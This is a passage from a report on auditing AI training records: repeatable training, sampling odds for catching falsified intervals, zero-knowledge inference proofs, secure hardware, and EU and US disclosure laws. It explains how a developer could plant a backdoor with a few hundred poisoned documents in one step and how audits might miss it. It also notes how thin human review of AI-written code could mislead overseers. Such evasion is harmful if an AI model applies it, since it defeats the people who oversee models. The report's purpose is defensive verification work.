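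This is slow on a single machine. At the speed Gensyn measured with eight H100s, one H100 would need about 15 minutes for a typical step and nearly two and a half years for the whole run. A laptop would take far longer. Gensyn's solution is to have many people certify different steps until together they have covered the whole run. If two of them disagree about a step, a third can settle it by repeating the step, because honest computations of the same step give the same result.

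If auditors covered every training step, from the random initial weights to the final ones, they would know that no undisclosed data had entered the model. This would rule out a backdoor planted with hidden documents, and it is a much stronger result than anything proof-of-learning offers. The auditors would still not know what the disclosed documents had taught the model.

The main drawback is that training with RepOps on 48 chips was about five times slower than with standard software, and calculating the hashes took up roughly another fifth of the running time. Gensyn therefore trained its model on a tenth as many tokens as Ai2 had used to pretrain a comparable model, OLMo 2 1B. Gensyn's model averaged 25.4 on a set of benchmarks, against 31.9 for Ai2's. Gensyn also used low-precision arithmetic to save time, which left its model with a somewhat higher loss. At that slowdown, a run that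 normally needs $100 million of computing would cost about $500 million, and a company is unlikely to spend that much to make the run auditable.

Some of this overhead comes from supporting many types of machine. Making a run repeatable on one type of chip adds much less overhead, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek reports only a minimal slowdown from its own software for this. But auditors would then need access to the same chips, which few outsiders own.

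RepOps is also proprietary, so people who check Gensyn's run depend on Gensyn's library. And the run consists only of pretraining. In principle a developer could log every answer a model gave during reinforcement learning, with its score, and auditors could repeat the grading and the updates. But if the model had visited a website that has since changed, they would have to rely on the developer's saved copy of the page.

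### How many intervals to check

Auditors who can't repeat a whole run can check a random part of it. Suppose a developer has falsified a fraction f of the intervals between checkpoints, and the auditor checks k of them at random. Each check misses the falsified ones with probability 1 − f, so the chance of catching at least one is:

1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

| Share of intervals falsified | 30 checks | 300 checks | 3,000 checks |
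|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 26% | 95% | more than 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3% | 26% | 95% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.3% | 3% | 26% |

If a fraction f of the intervals is false, an auditor needs about 3/f random checks to have a 95 per cent chance of finding one, by the rule of three. Random checks therefore work well against a developer who has invented much of a log, but poorly against one who has changed a single interval. An auditor who never checks the same interval twice does a little better, but would still have to rerun 9,500 of 10,000 intervals to have a 95 per cent chance of finding the single false one.

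One interval may be enough to do harm, since as few as 250 planted documents could give a model a backdoor. The documents in Gensyn's dataset average 1,356 tokens, so 250 of them come to about 340,000 tokens and would fit into a typical step of the run, which used 4.7 million. It is uncertain whether planting them all in one step would work as well.

The calculation also depends on the developer committing to the whole log before the auditor chooses which intervals to check. Otherwise the developer could wait for the choice and falsify the other intervals. For the same reason, the auditor should choose unpredictably, and can then run extra checks on intervals where the weights moved unusually far.

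Even a small chance of detection can deter a developer if the penalty is large enough. With a 3 per cent chance of being caught, a developer can expect to lose by cheating once the penalty is more than about 32 times the gain. That threat might well deter a company worried about its licence, but it might not deter a state that thinks its security is at stake.

### Checking a claim without seeing the data

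All these methods require somebody outside the company to see the data and the weights, which most developers want to keep secret. Zero-knowledge proofs can avoid this disclosure by letting a developer convince a checker that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

The developer first publishes a commitment to the secret weights. It then writes the calculation it wants to prove as a very large set of equations, which hold only if every addition and multiplication was correct. In one common method, it encodes the numbers so that a single error spoils a large part of the encoding. The checker can therefore examine a few random places and still be almost certain to notice one wrong step among billions, which a random check of training intervals can't do. The developer also mixes in random numbers so that those places reveal nothing about the weights. If a hash determines the places,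 the checker doesn't need to take part while the developer makes the proof.

A company might use such a proof to show that a secret model gave the answers behind a published test score. It might also show that no document in its dataset has the same hash as any file on a forbidden list, although a reworded copy of such a file would have a different hash.

Proofs of this kind used to be too slow to be practical for large models. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (November 2026) describes FlashProve, a prototype that proves that a particular committed model produced a particular reply. The team tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights and uses about 17 billion of them for each token.

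According to Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, committing to the weights takes about 39 minutes, and one commitment covers roughly 16 million requests. One H100 chip can prove about 110 tokens per second. A proof for a request of the maximum length, 1,024 tokens, is 18.78 megabytes, and an ordinary processor can check it in 17 to 21 seconds. Proving an answer takes about 72 times as much chip time as producing it, and about 94 times under the heaviest load the team tested.

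Proving every answer would take too much computing, but a regulator could ask for proofs of a random sample. Proving one answer in 1,000 would add 7 to 9 per cent to the computing needed. These checks would catch a company that often substituted a cheaper model, but probably not one that did so once.

Users also need to trust the software. Anthropic's team proved properties of the protocol in Lean, a proof-checking language, and used Lean to write a slow reference checker. According to Pogorelec, the team does not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code match, so people still have to compare them by hand.

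FlashProve concerns a model's answers, not its training, so a model with a backdoor would still produce valid proofs. The technique is still useful for development records, because a test result matters only if the company serves the tested model. *AViD Workshop 2026*, an account of a meeting on AI verification held by the research organisation FAR.AI, states that proving which version is running is technically tractable with current methods. However, companies often compress a model before they serve it, and the compressed file has a different hash from the last training checkpoint, so the record would have to include the compression step too.

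Proving a large training run would be far harder, because the proof would have to cover trillions of tokens instead of about a thousand, as well as every change to the weights. If the overhead were again 72 times, which is only a guess, proving a $100 million run would cost $7.2 billion.

Secure hardware is much cheaper. Some processors can keep data encrypted except inside a protected area, hash the program running there, and sign the hash with a key that the manufacturer built into the chip. *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines*, which Anthropic wrote with the security company Pattern Labs, describes how servers with such processors could protect users' conversations and Anthropic's model weights.

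The same method would suit an audit. The company and the auditor agree on a program, such as one that searches the training data for instructions on making pathogens, and both hash it. The company runs the program on its data inside the protected area. The auditor receives only the result and a signature showing that the agreed program produced it. However, both sides have to trust the chip's maker, and anyone who extracted the key could sign false results. Two governments that distrust each other may not accept a chip that either could have tampered with. Choi and colleagues suggest running the checks instead on a cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection.

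### Finding what the company left out

None of these techniques can show that a record is complete. A proof covers only the files that the company committed to, so it wouldn't reveal a notebook that nobody hashed. Even if outsiders repeated every step of a training run, they wouldn't learn about a separate run with worse results or a failed test on the finished model.

Companies can make some omissions harder. A scheduling program could give every run and every test a number when it starts, before anyone knows the result, and add that number to the public chain of hashes. If number 412 has no result, somebody has to explain why. Registers of clinical trials discourage researchers from burying bad results in much the same way. The method works only for jobs that go through the scheduler.

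Computing power leaves traces that are harder to avoid. Brundage and colleagues suggest comparing declared chip-hours with logged ones. This could expose a hidden pretraining run, which would occupy thousands of chips for weeks, but smaller jobs would fall within the margin of error. A company with 100,000 chips has 876 million chip-hours a year, while Gensyn's entire run took about 34,000. If the accounts were accurate to within 1 per cent, the unexplained hours could cover more than 250 such runs. Tests and short fine-tuning runs usually take even fewer chip-hours.

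The auditor must also know how efficiently the chips were working. Gensyn's run used about 5 per cent of the chips' theoretical capacity, compared with 27 per cent for standard software on the same cluster. A dishonest company could declare a slow run, do the work quickly and use the remaining time for something else. It could also claim that the chips were busy answering customers. According to *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026), one use Anthropic sees for its proofs is to let regulators confirm that hardware was serving answers.

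In an agreement between states, the records would not cover a data centre that a state had not declared. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, notes that the political feasibility of an agreement on AI can depend on whether each state can tell if the others are complying. Checking compliance would therefore involve looking for undeclared data centres as well as counting the chips in known ones.

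Interviews can reveal smaller omissions. An auditor can ask several employees separately about the problems they remember and look for each one in the log. Suppose the log lists 200 incidents, and the employees mention 30, of which 24 are in the log. If the employees' memories are a fair sample, the log contains about 80 per cent of all incidents, so there were roughly 250 in total. METR used the same reasoning to check for missing transcripts in the Hugging Face case. This method makes the log seem more complete than it is if employees avoid mentioning incidents the company left out, as they might if a manager is in the room.

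Whistleblowers can report things that no auditor thought to ask about. A secret is much more likely to come out when many people know it. If each of 50 people had a 2 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that at least one would do so would be 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64 per cent. With three people, it would be about 6 per cent. A large hidden training run would therefore be difficult to keep quiet for long, but two or three people could probably keep quiet about a discarded test. However, people who know the same secret tend to share loyalties and fears, so their decisions are not really independent, and all 50 may stay silent.

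A whistleblower may also be mistaken or hold a grudge, but the hashes can help investigators check a leaked file. If the file's hash matches one that the company committed to earlier, the company can't easily dismiss the file as a fake. If it matches none, either the company left the file out of the record or somebody forged it, and investigators will have to question people and search the company's machines to find out which.

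## What must developers disclose, and what do they disclose?

Outsiders can check a development record only if the developer shares it, and until recently hardly any law required AI developers to do so. The European Union and several US states now require developers to disclose some information about how they build and test their models, mostly in the form of summaries, safety policies and incident reports. The public has no right to see a company's logs, graders or checkpoints, and only a few officials could demand them.

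| Duty | Who has it | What they disclose, and to whom | Starts | Records it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, technical documentation | Providers of general-purpose models, except most open-source ones | Design, data, training methods, computing and tests, to regulators who ask | August 2025 (August 2027 for older models) | Training and testing, plus reasons for the main design choices |
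| EU AI Act, training summary | All providers of general-purpose models | A summary of the training data, to the public | Same dates | Training (data only) |
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk duties | Providers of the most powerful models | Risk tests and serious incidents, to regulators | Same dates | Testing, and incidents from the build record |
| California AB 2013 | Developers of generative AI that Californians can use | A data summary under twelve headings, to the public | January 2026 | Training (data only) |
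| California SB 53 | Frontier developers, with most duties only for those with revenue above $500 million | Safety framework and release reports to the public; incidents to the state | January 2026 | Summaries of testing; procedures and incidents from the build record |
| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Safety framework to the public; incidents to the state | January 2027 | Procedures and incidents from the build record |
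| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Safety framework, release reports and risk summaries to the public; access for auditors | January 2027 (audits from 2028) | Summaries of testing; procedures from the build record; possibly more for auditors |

### Europe's two kinds of document

The AI Act has the most demanding rules. Under Article 53, the provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation on the model's architecture and size, the training methods, where the data came from and how the provider cleaned it, the computing power used, and the tests it ran and their results. The provider must also explain its main design choices and the reasons and assumptions behind them.

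This comes closer to a full training record than any other duty in the table, but the provider still writes the description. The Act requires the provider to state what it designed the model to optimise for. It does not explicitly require the provider to supply every version of a grader, or the abandoned runs and discarded tests. The hypothetical company that replaced its faulty grader at step 4,000 could probably describe grader 4 accurately without mentioning grader 3.

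The documentation goes, on request, to national authorities and to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. They must protect any trade secrets in it. Companies that build the model into their own products get a shorter version.

The public gets only a summary of the training data. In July 2025 the Commission published a template in which developers list the main datasets, the top 10 per cent of scraped websites by volume of content, and the size of the data in broad bands. For text, one band runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. Gensyn's training run on 400 billion tokens would fall into the same band as a run 20 times as large.

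The Act places extra duties on providers of the most powerful models because it treats these models as a possible "systemic risk". It presumes that any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations poses such a risk. Providers must test these models, including by attacking them, and report serious incidents.

The Commission also backs a voluntary Code of Practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply. The Code includes a standard form for the technical documentation, and signatories promise to keep old versions of the documentation for ten years. Signatories whose models pose systemic risk also send the AI Office a report on the risks and how they have dealt with them.

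These duties began on 2 August 2025 for new models, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself, ask for access to source code, and fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In principle, one regulator can therefore examine the underlying material as well as the company's description of it.

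The Act's reporting duty may not cover incidents inside a company, because its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they are put on the market. A company whose staff-only research model caused an incident like the Hugging Face intrusion might argue that it had nothing to report. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* warns that the duty has important limitations, and says regulators should interpret the rules in light of their purpose so that similar incidents do not go unreported. It also cites two other incidents from 2026, one involving RubyGems, a library of shared software, and one involving an Australian government health portal.

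### Safety frameworks in three US states

California has two laws with different aims. One, AB 2013, requires developers of generative AI systems released since January 2022 to provide a "high-level summary" of the training datasets. The summary's twelve headings include the types of data, how the developer acquired and cleaned it, and whether it contains private, copyrighted or synthetic material (Orr, 2026, *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*).

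SB 53 is about catastrophic risk, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and limit such risks. With each new frontier model, they must publish a report that summarises the risk assessments and outside evaluators' role in them. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days and send it summaries of the risks from their internal use of models. The internal-use duty is unusual because it covers some of the period before release.

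A developer may black out trade secrets and security details in the documents it publishes under SB 53. It must then describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and keep the full text for five years. The rule is modest but useful, because an investigator at least knows that something is missing and that the company should still have it. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 per cent of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold.

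The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as all covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. New York's RAISE Act requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), compared with 15 days in California. With the shorter deadline, the state learns of an incident sooner but probably gets a less complete account of its cause.

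Illinois goes further with SB 315, which requires an annual audit by an independent third party. According to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, it also sets out what auditors can see, what developers must keep and how much of the results they must publish. The coalition, which campaigns for such laws, compares the auditors to the accounting firms that check company accounts. But AI auditors have few detailed standards to work to, and those for accountants took decades to develop.

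States are trying to fill that gap. California's SB 813 calls for a state agency to convene working groups on standards for auditors, and the state's AB 1405 sets up a register and bars unregistered people from offering AI audits. Virginia has ordered a study of how it might license AI auditors. A September 2026 White House accord with AI companies also concerns auditors. Until the first audits under SB 315 take place in 2028, it will be hard to tell whether auditors read the underlying records or mostly check that a company has followed its own framework.

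### How much companies publish

Since 2023, researchers at Stanford and other universities have scored AI companies in the Foundation Model Transparency Index. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025), scores each company on 100 indicators, with one point for each it satisfies. Thirty-four indicators cover the resources that go into a model, such as data and computing, 30 cover the model itself, including tests and release, and 36 cover what happens when people use it.

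The team contacted 23 companies. Seven submitted reports, half as many as the year before. The team compiled reports on six others from public material, with the help of an AI agent. Two researchers separately scored each of the 1,300 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 89.4 per cent and settled the rest by discussion. Companies could then object or supply more information, which raised the average score by nearly ten points.

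Even so, the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to just over 40, close to the first edition's 37. The fall makes matters look somewhat worse than they are, because the researchers changed the test. Of the 100 indicators, 55 are new and only nine are unchanged. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's official page, explains that the team made several indicators stricter so that companies would earn points only for useful information.

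The set of companies changed as well. The index included Elon Musk's xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney for the first time, and each scored 14. Without them, the average would have been about 45.5.

Some of the decline is real, though. The Israeli developer AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025. Fewer companies than before described the stages of their model's training. Meta's score fell by 29 points and the French developer Mistral's by 37, which seems too much for stricter marking alone to explain.

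IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, and earned all 34 points for resources. Midjourney and Mistral earned none of those points, and OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI earned at most three each. Wan and colleagues conclude that companies are opaque mostly by choice, since nothing prevents a company from scoring very high. That is partly right, but IBM sells mainly to businesses that want such documentation, and its flagship model is not a contender for the most powerful in the world, so OpenAI or Google would have more to lose from disclosure.

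IBM disclosed that its Granite 3 8B model cost about $10 million: $4 million for processing the data, $2 million for trying out settings, $2 million for post-training and related experiments, and $2 million for the final pretraining run. A record of the final pretraining run alone would therefore leave out four-fifths of the spending.

Companies scored lowest on the training record, earning on average 15 per cent of the points for the properties of their data, such as its size and mix of languages, 26 per cent for computing and 31 per cent for how they acquired data. They scored about as badly on how many people use their models (25 per cent) and on the models' impact (29 per cent).

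Twelve of the 13 companies published test results on what their models can do, but only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat the tests. Four companies published risk evaluations when they released a model, and only IBM's could be repeated. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests.

The index measures little of the build record. Companies earn points for a change log, an organisational chart and a procedure for reporting incidents, but none for records of failed runs, waivers or discarded tests. A company can sometimes earn a point by saying it lacks the information and naming whoever has it. A high score shows that a company has answered many questions, but the researchers do not check the answers against the company's internal files.

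### Europe's training summaries

Before the Commission could fine anyone, the biggest developers largely ignored the duty to publish a training summary. In *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025), Open Future, a European group that campaigns for a more open internet, reprinted everything that OpenAI, Google and Mistral had published about the data for three new models. Each passage is a sentence or a short paragraph long.

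| Type of data mentioned | OpenAI, GPT-5 | Google, Gemini 3 Pro | Mistral, Mistral 3 Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public internet data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Licensed or partners' data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Data from users | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Data from staff or human trainers | Yes | Yes | No |
| Synthetic data | No | Yes | Yes |
| Amounts, named datasets or websites | None | None | None |

All three companies had signed the Code of Practice. A publisher could not tell from their statements whether a company had used the publisher's books, and a safety researcher could learn nothing from them about what had shaped the model's behaviour.

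Open Future suggests two reasons for the silence. Companies may be waiting for someone else to publish first, since there was no penalty for delay. They may also be reluctant to confirm that they all train on much the same material, almost everything on the public internet. If that is right, a completed template would be of little use to competitors. But it would help copyright holders who wanted to sue, which seems at least as likely a reason for caution.

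Smaller developers have shown that the template is manageable. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes a Mozilla-supported assessment that applied a new grading method to five summaries developers had already published, mostly from open-source projects. Four passed, including those for Hugging Face's SmolLM and the Swiss model Apertus, which got top marks throughout. The summary for Microsoft's Phi failed.

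Blankvoort and colleagues, who published in March 2026, could find no summary from OpenAI, Google or xAI to assess. Their argument that a rich company can do what a small team has done is persuasive about the effort involved but less so about the risk, because an open project that chose its data carefully and always meant to publish it has less to fear from disclosure. Five summaries that developers published early are also unlikely to be typical of the rest.

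Both assessments describe how companies behaved when nobody could punish them. The Commission's powers should have changed the incentives in August 2026, but in late October Orr still called early compliance with the European and Californian rules "broad and vague at best". OpenAI's notice under the California law, for example, lists public internet sources, licensed datasets, synthetic data, human-labelled data and user data. This adds synthetic data to the types in the GPT-5 statement, but copyright holders cannot learn from it whether OpenAI used their work.

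### The choices behind a dataset

More detailed summaries might not help as much as campaigners hope. Orr mainly objects that a list of contents reveals little about why a developer included something, or what it considered and rejected. For example, companies collect web pages using programs called crawlers, but outsiders don't know how these find new pages or which pages they collect first. Research on crawlers suggests that such choices can favour older, well-linked, English-language sites run by institutions. Two companies could both truthfully list "public web pages" but have quite different collections.

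Orr also argues that dataset documentation, much like a model card, makes trial and error look planned. Readers cannot see that there were choices to make, so they cannot dispute them.

The objection is strong against the public summaries but applies less to the EU's technical documentation, where providers must give reasons for their main design choices. European law therefore already requires part of what Orr wants, but only regulators see it. Reasons written up for a regulator may be as tidied up afterwards as any other account, so an official who wanted to know what staff thought at the time would have to ask for their notes.

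Lists are still useful. Anthropic could not have traced the imaginary chicken company to its source from a statement of reasons. An auditor looking for the source of a fault needs the contents, and someone judging whether a developer was careless also needs the reasons.

### Trade secrets and free speech

xAI sued to stop even the summaries that AB 2013 requires. The company argued that the law forces it to reveal trade secrets, contrary to the Fifth Amendment of the US Constitution, and compels it to speak, contrary to the First. Orr reports that a federal court in California denied the challenge in March 2026 and that xAI is appealing.

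The trade-secret argument rests on the Fifth Amendment, which bars the government from taking private property for public use without fair compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a dispute over pesticide safety data, the US Supreme Court accepted that trade secrets can count as such property. But it also held that a company has little reason to expect secrecy if it hands over data knowing that the law allows the government to disclose it. AI developers have known about AB 2013 since California adopted it in September 2024. Their argument is probably stronger for systems they released before then, which the law also covers.

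How much a developer could lose by disclosing also depends on the level of detail. OpenAI's notice could hardly help a competitor, but a list of exact sources, filter rules and mixtures might, because companies spend a lot of money finding out which data works. Those details would also be the most useful to an auditor. California can defend its law more easily because the law requires so little.

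The free-speech argument rests on the principle that the government can't normally tell people what to say. US courts have long been more willing to let it require factual statements in commerce. In *Zauderer* (1985), a case about lawyers' advertisements, the Supreme Court allowed states to require "purely factual and uncontroversial information" under certain conditions. The size of a dataset is factual. But a company facing copyright claims might consider it controversial to state that its data contains copyrighted books, and might also argue that a dataset notice is not an advertisement.

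Safety frameworks could raise harder questions than dataset notices because a company must give its opinion on which risks are serious and what response is acceptable. Developers have an interest in the appeal because a broad ruling for xAI could weaken other disclosure laws, though a narrow one might affect only AB 2013.

### A federal framework that the public can't read

The US government has its own process for reviewing the most powerful models before release, but has kept the rules secret. On 2 June 2026, President Trump ordered officials to create a voluntary framework. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft, and officials finished the framework by the start of August. It is supposed to help developers and the government decide whether it covers a model under development, and to set rules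 on confidentiality, cybersecurity and intellectual property.

Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports, citing three people familiar with the discussions, that the White House would show the details of its AI framework only to participating companies. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) lists what this leaves unknown, including which models are covered, where the thresholds lie and which "trusted partners" get early access. Smaller AI companies objected. A start-up that doesn't know the threshold can't tell whether its next model will cross it.

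Protect Democracy, a non-profit organisation, requested the documents from four agencies under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August. Its *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) argued that the records would lose their value within weeks because new models were already going through the review. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) explains why the organisation sued at the start of September. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026).

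The government then produced 132 pages of records, which revealed the framework only "very partly", according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). Protect Democracy narrowed its request in mid-September. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration later declined to produce key documents despite a September agreement.

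That refusal came on 30 October. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the government's list of what it held back:

- a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July
- a seven-page draft of an executive order, which the government cites as the record of its legal authority
- 28 messages, 46 pages in all, telling AI companies which trusted partners could have a model before its release.

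The government withheld all 60 pages and said it could not release any part separately. It claimed that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security", and also cited a law about sharing cybersecurity information, commercial confidentiality and the privacy of official deliberations. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these claims.

The claims are more convincing for some documents than for others. The government says it took the names of the trusted partners from the companies' confidential customer lists, which a business might reasonably want to protect. Officials may also have good reason to hide particular test questions. It is harder to see why people outside the process cannot know what kind of model is covered or what sort of evidence a developer must provide.

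Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, wrote to the president on 9 September with other signatories ranging from Americans for Prosperity, on the right, to the Center for American Progress, on the left. The signatories accepted that the government might withhold some portions of the framework, but called for publication of its standards, requirements, structure and operational details. They warned that a framework known only to the largest companies could entrench those companies, and that Congress needed to see it before writing its own rules.

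Secrecy also limits how much a successful review can reassure anyone. If the government tested a model and then allowed its release, outsiders would have to trust the officials much as they now trust the companies, because they would not know which version was tested, for what risks, or what result would have made the officials object.

### Disclosing how AI builds AI

Several proposals for public disclosure are before Congress. A bipartisan bill described in Bloomberg Law's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework* (2026) would make developers of the largest models publish certain information about their training. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, would set the requirements. *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, September 2026) describes a Senate measure that would have the FTC enforce disclosure by certain AI companies.

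Other drafts would replace state rules with federal ones. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes a June proposal that would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws aimed at AI model development. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes a September Senate draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws.

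Companies want a single set of rules because complying with several states' rules is expensive. But a weak federal law could leave outsiders with less information than SB 53 and SB 315 give them. In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation and other groups asked for federal minimum requirements that states could exceed, including mandatory independent audits. They wrote that voluntary transparency reaches "only as far as tech companies will allow". Any bill that has not become law when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse.

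None of the laws in force deals directly with a newer part of the build record, the work AI systems do to develop their successors. In October 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed requiring firms to disclose how they use AI to develop new models. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the aim is to give Washington a closer look at AI's role in that work.

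The group had already outlined such a duty in August. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) calls for developers to report confidentially to the federal government every quarter. The reports would be built around figures that an auditor could check and would cover how well people still oversee automated research. Developers would also have to report any material change within four business days. The reasoning is that AI could speed up development so much that safety standards, which officials review on a fixed schedule, fall behind without anyone outside the companies noticing.

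Useful figures may be hard to choose. The share of code that AI writes is easy to count, but it shows little about who decides what to build or whether anyone reads the code. A company could report that a person approved every change even if that person had only ten seconds to review each one. Officials would learn more from the approval records, including the time each approval took and the number of changes staff refused, than from a quarterly total.

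## Who needs access, and how much?

How much of a development record someone should see depends on what they have to decide. A person choosing a chatbot has little use for a training log, and a government can't tell from a model card whether a rival is keeping to a treaty. The table gives a suggested minimum for each kind of reader.

| Reader | What they must decide | The least that would help |
|---|---|---|
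| The public | Whether to use a product, and which rules to support | A plain account of what the system is for, how it has failed, who checked it and how thoroughly |
| Independent scientists | Whether a published finding is right, and what caused it | Lasting access to the exact version tested, with the test code; to study causes, also checkpoints and samples of the training data |
| Business customers | Whether the system suits their own use | Results on tasks like theirs for the version they will get, a chance to run their own tests, and notice of changes |
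| Auditors | Whether to put their name to a company's claim | Enough to check that claim without taking the company's word for it |
| Regulators | Whether to step in | The auditor's full report, incident reports, and the power to demand the records behind them |
| Rival developers | Whether they have the same problem, and whether they can afford to be careful | Accounts of failures and fixes, and confirmation that competitors follow the same rules |
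| Other governments | Whether to keep to an agreement | Proof that the other side is within the agreed limits |

More facts would not help most of the public much. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of federal home loans in the United States, where 50 different disclosure forms overwhelm borrowers. It recommends writing disclosure rules for journalists, academics and non-profit organisations, who can explain the material to everyone else. Most people will have to rely on someone with more access, so they need to know who that is and what that person could see.

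Business customers can read more technical material, but a general audit may not cover what they plan to do. They also need to know when the developer changes the model. Brundage and colleagues want every audit certificate to name the model version and safety settings it covers, and to lapse when either changes.

Companies would be most reluctant to give access to rival developers and foreign governments, but these groups may need the least detail. A government that trusts nobody needs very thorough checks, though perhaps only of a narrow claim, such as that no training run exceeded an agreed amount of computing. An auditor acceptable to both sides could confirm that without revealing anyone's methods.

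### From a description of the data to the data itself

Shen and colleagues divide access to training data into five levels. At level 1a, the developer describes the dataset, including its size, its sources, how staff filtered it, and whether it contains personal or copyrighted material. Level 1b covers how the developer got the data, including licences, consent and suppliers, and what the people who labelled it were paid.

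The other three levels give some access to the data itself. At level 2a, an outsider can submit a document and learn whether it is in the dataset. Level 2b provides samples, or the prompts that produced synthetic data, and level 2c provides everything.

The level of access people need depends on what they want to know. Someone who wants to avoid products trained on personal data could, in principle, rely on level 1a. A novelist who wants to know whether a particular book is in the data needs level 2a, but Shen and colleagues found that no current policy requires it. An auditor needs a large random sample or the full dataset to check whether the data represents the people a system will serve. The auditor still can't tell from the data alone whether the model is fair, because a developer can correct for unbalanced data during training or introduce a bias that the data didn't contain.

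Membership queries are also hard to answer. Exact searches miss reworded text, just as they miss reworded test questions, and a language model can sometimes reproduce a passage word for word without having trained on it, by piecing it together from fragments. An author who gets a model to recite a paragraph therefore has good evidence, but not proof, that the book was in the data.

### Three ways for disclosure to fail

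Shen and colleagues think disclosure policies rest on three fallacies, each of which leaves a gap between what lawmakers promise and what people get. One is the specification gap, where the law requires information that can't serve the law's purpose. For example, California's AB 2013 requires developers to say whether their data includes copyrighted work, but that answer is too vague to help the novelist.

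The enforcement gap appears when nobody checks the disclosures. Shen and colleagues find that nutrition labels on food, to which campaigners often compare AI documentation, are a poor model. In 1994 the FDA sampled products at random and found that 48 per cent misstated their vitamin A and C content. The agency later stopped random checks, and from 1998 to 2008 it obtained only two court injunctions for misleading labels.

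AB 2013 may do worse, because it names no agency to enforce it. California would probably have to use its unfair-competition law, which caps the penalty at $2,500 per violation. A developer may sensibly risk that penalty rather than publish an honest notice, which could help a copyright owner bring a much larger claim.

Even accurate disclosure can leave an impact gap, meaning that it doesn't change what anyone does. Customers can't punish developers for using copyrighted books if every good model was trained on them. Companies can also comply in unhelpful ways. After US rules required sesame to be labelled as an allergen, more products listed it, because makers were less likely to face a penalty for listing it unnecessarily than for leaving it out. An AI developer could similarly list thousands of sources without indicating which ones mattered.

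The impact gap is a stronger objection to public disclosure than to giving records to a regulator, because a regulator can order a company to change a product without waiting for customers to leave. The enforcement gap affects both kinds of access. Officials who receive technical documentation but have no staff to check it are not much better off than shoppers reading a label.

### What evaluators would see under the European code

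The European Union's Code of Practice requires signatories to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access to their most powerful models, but does not define the word. The Code allows three standards: "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" methods. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes a level of access for each standard. Every level combines access to the model, information about it, and time.

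At Access Level 1, evaluators can only query the model, though in several versions, including checkpoints and one that hasn't been trained to refuse harmful requests. They can read its full reasoning and switch off its safety filters. The company tells them which sensitive topics the training data included or left out, and makes statements about its own tests. Evaluators have at least 20 working days. This level of access might be enough for a minor update.

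At Level 2, which is for models with significantly greater abilities, evaluators can also train the model further on their own data and see the probability it gives to each possible next word. The company describes how it ran its own tests. At Level 3, evaluators can examine and alter the model's internal activity, and they receive a detailed breakdown of the training data and the full reports and transcripts of internal tests. They also get more than 20 days, so that they have time to use this access.

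Charnock and colleagues think companies could already offer Level 2 access. In practice, outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. But if evaluators get more time, the company may keep changing the model, and they could spend a month on a version nobody will use.

Because the levels are tied to existing practice, companies can keep the standard low by disclosing little. Level 2, for example, gives evaluators no more information about the training data than Level 1, because Charnock and colleagues could find no leading company that had disclosed more. None of the three levels lists reward signals or graders, although these contributed to some of the best-documented surprises.

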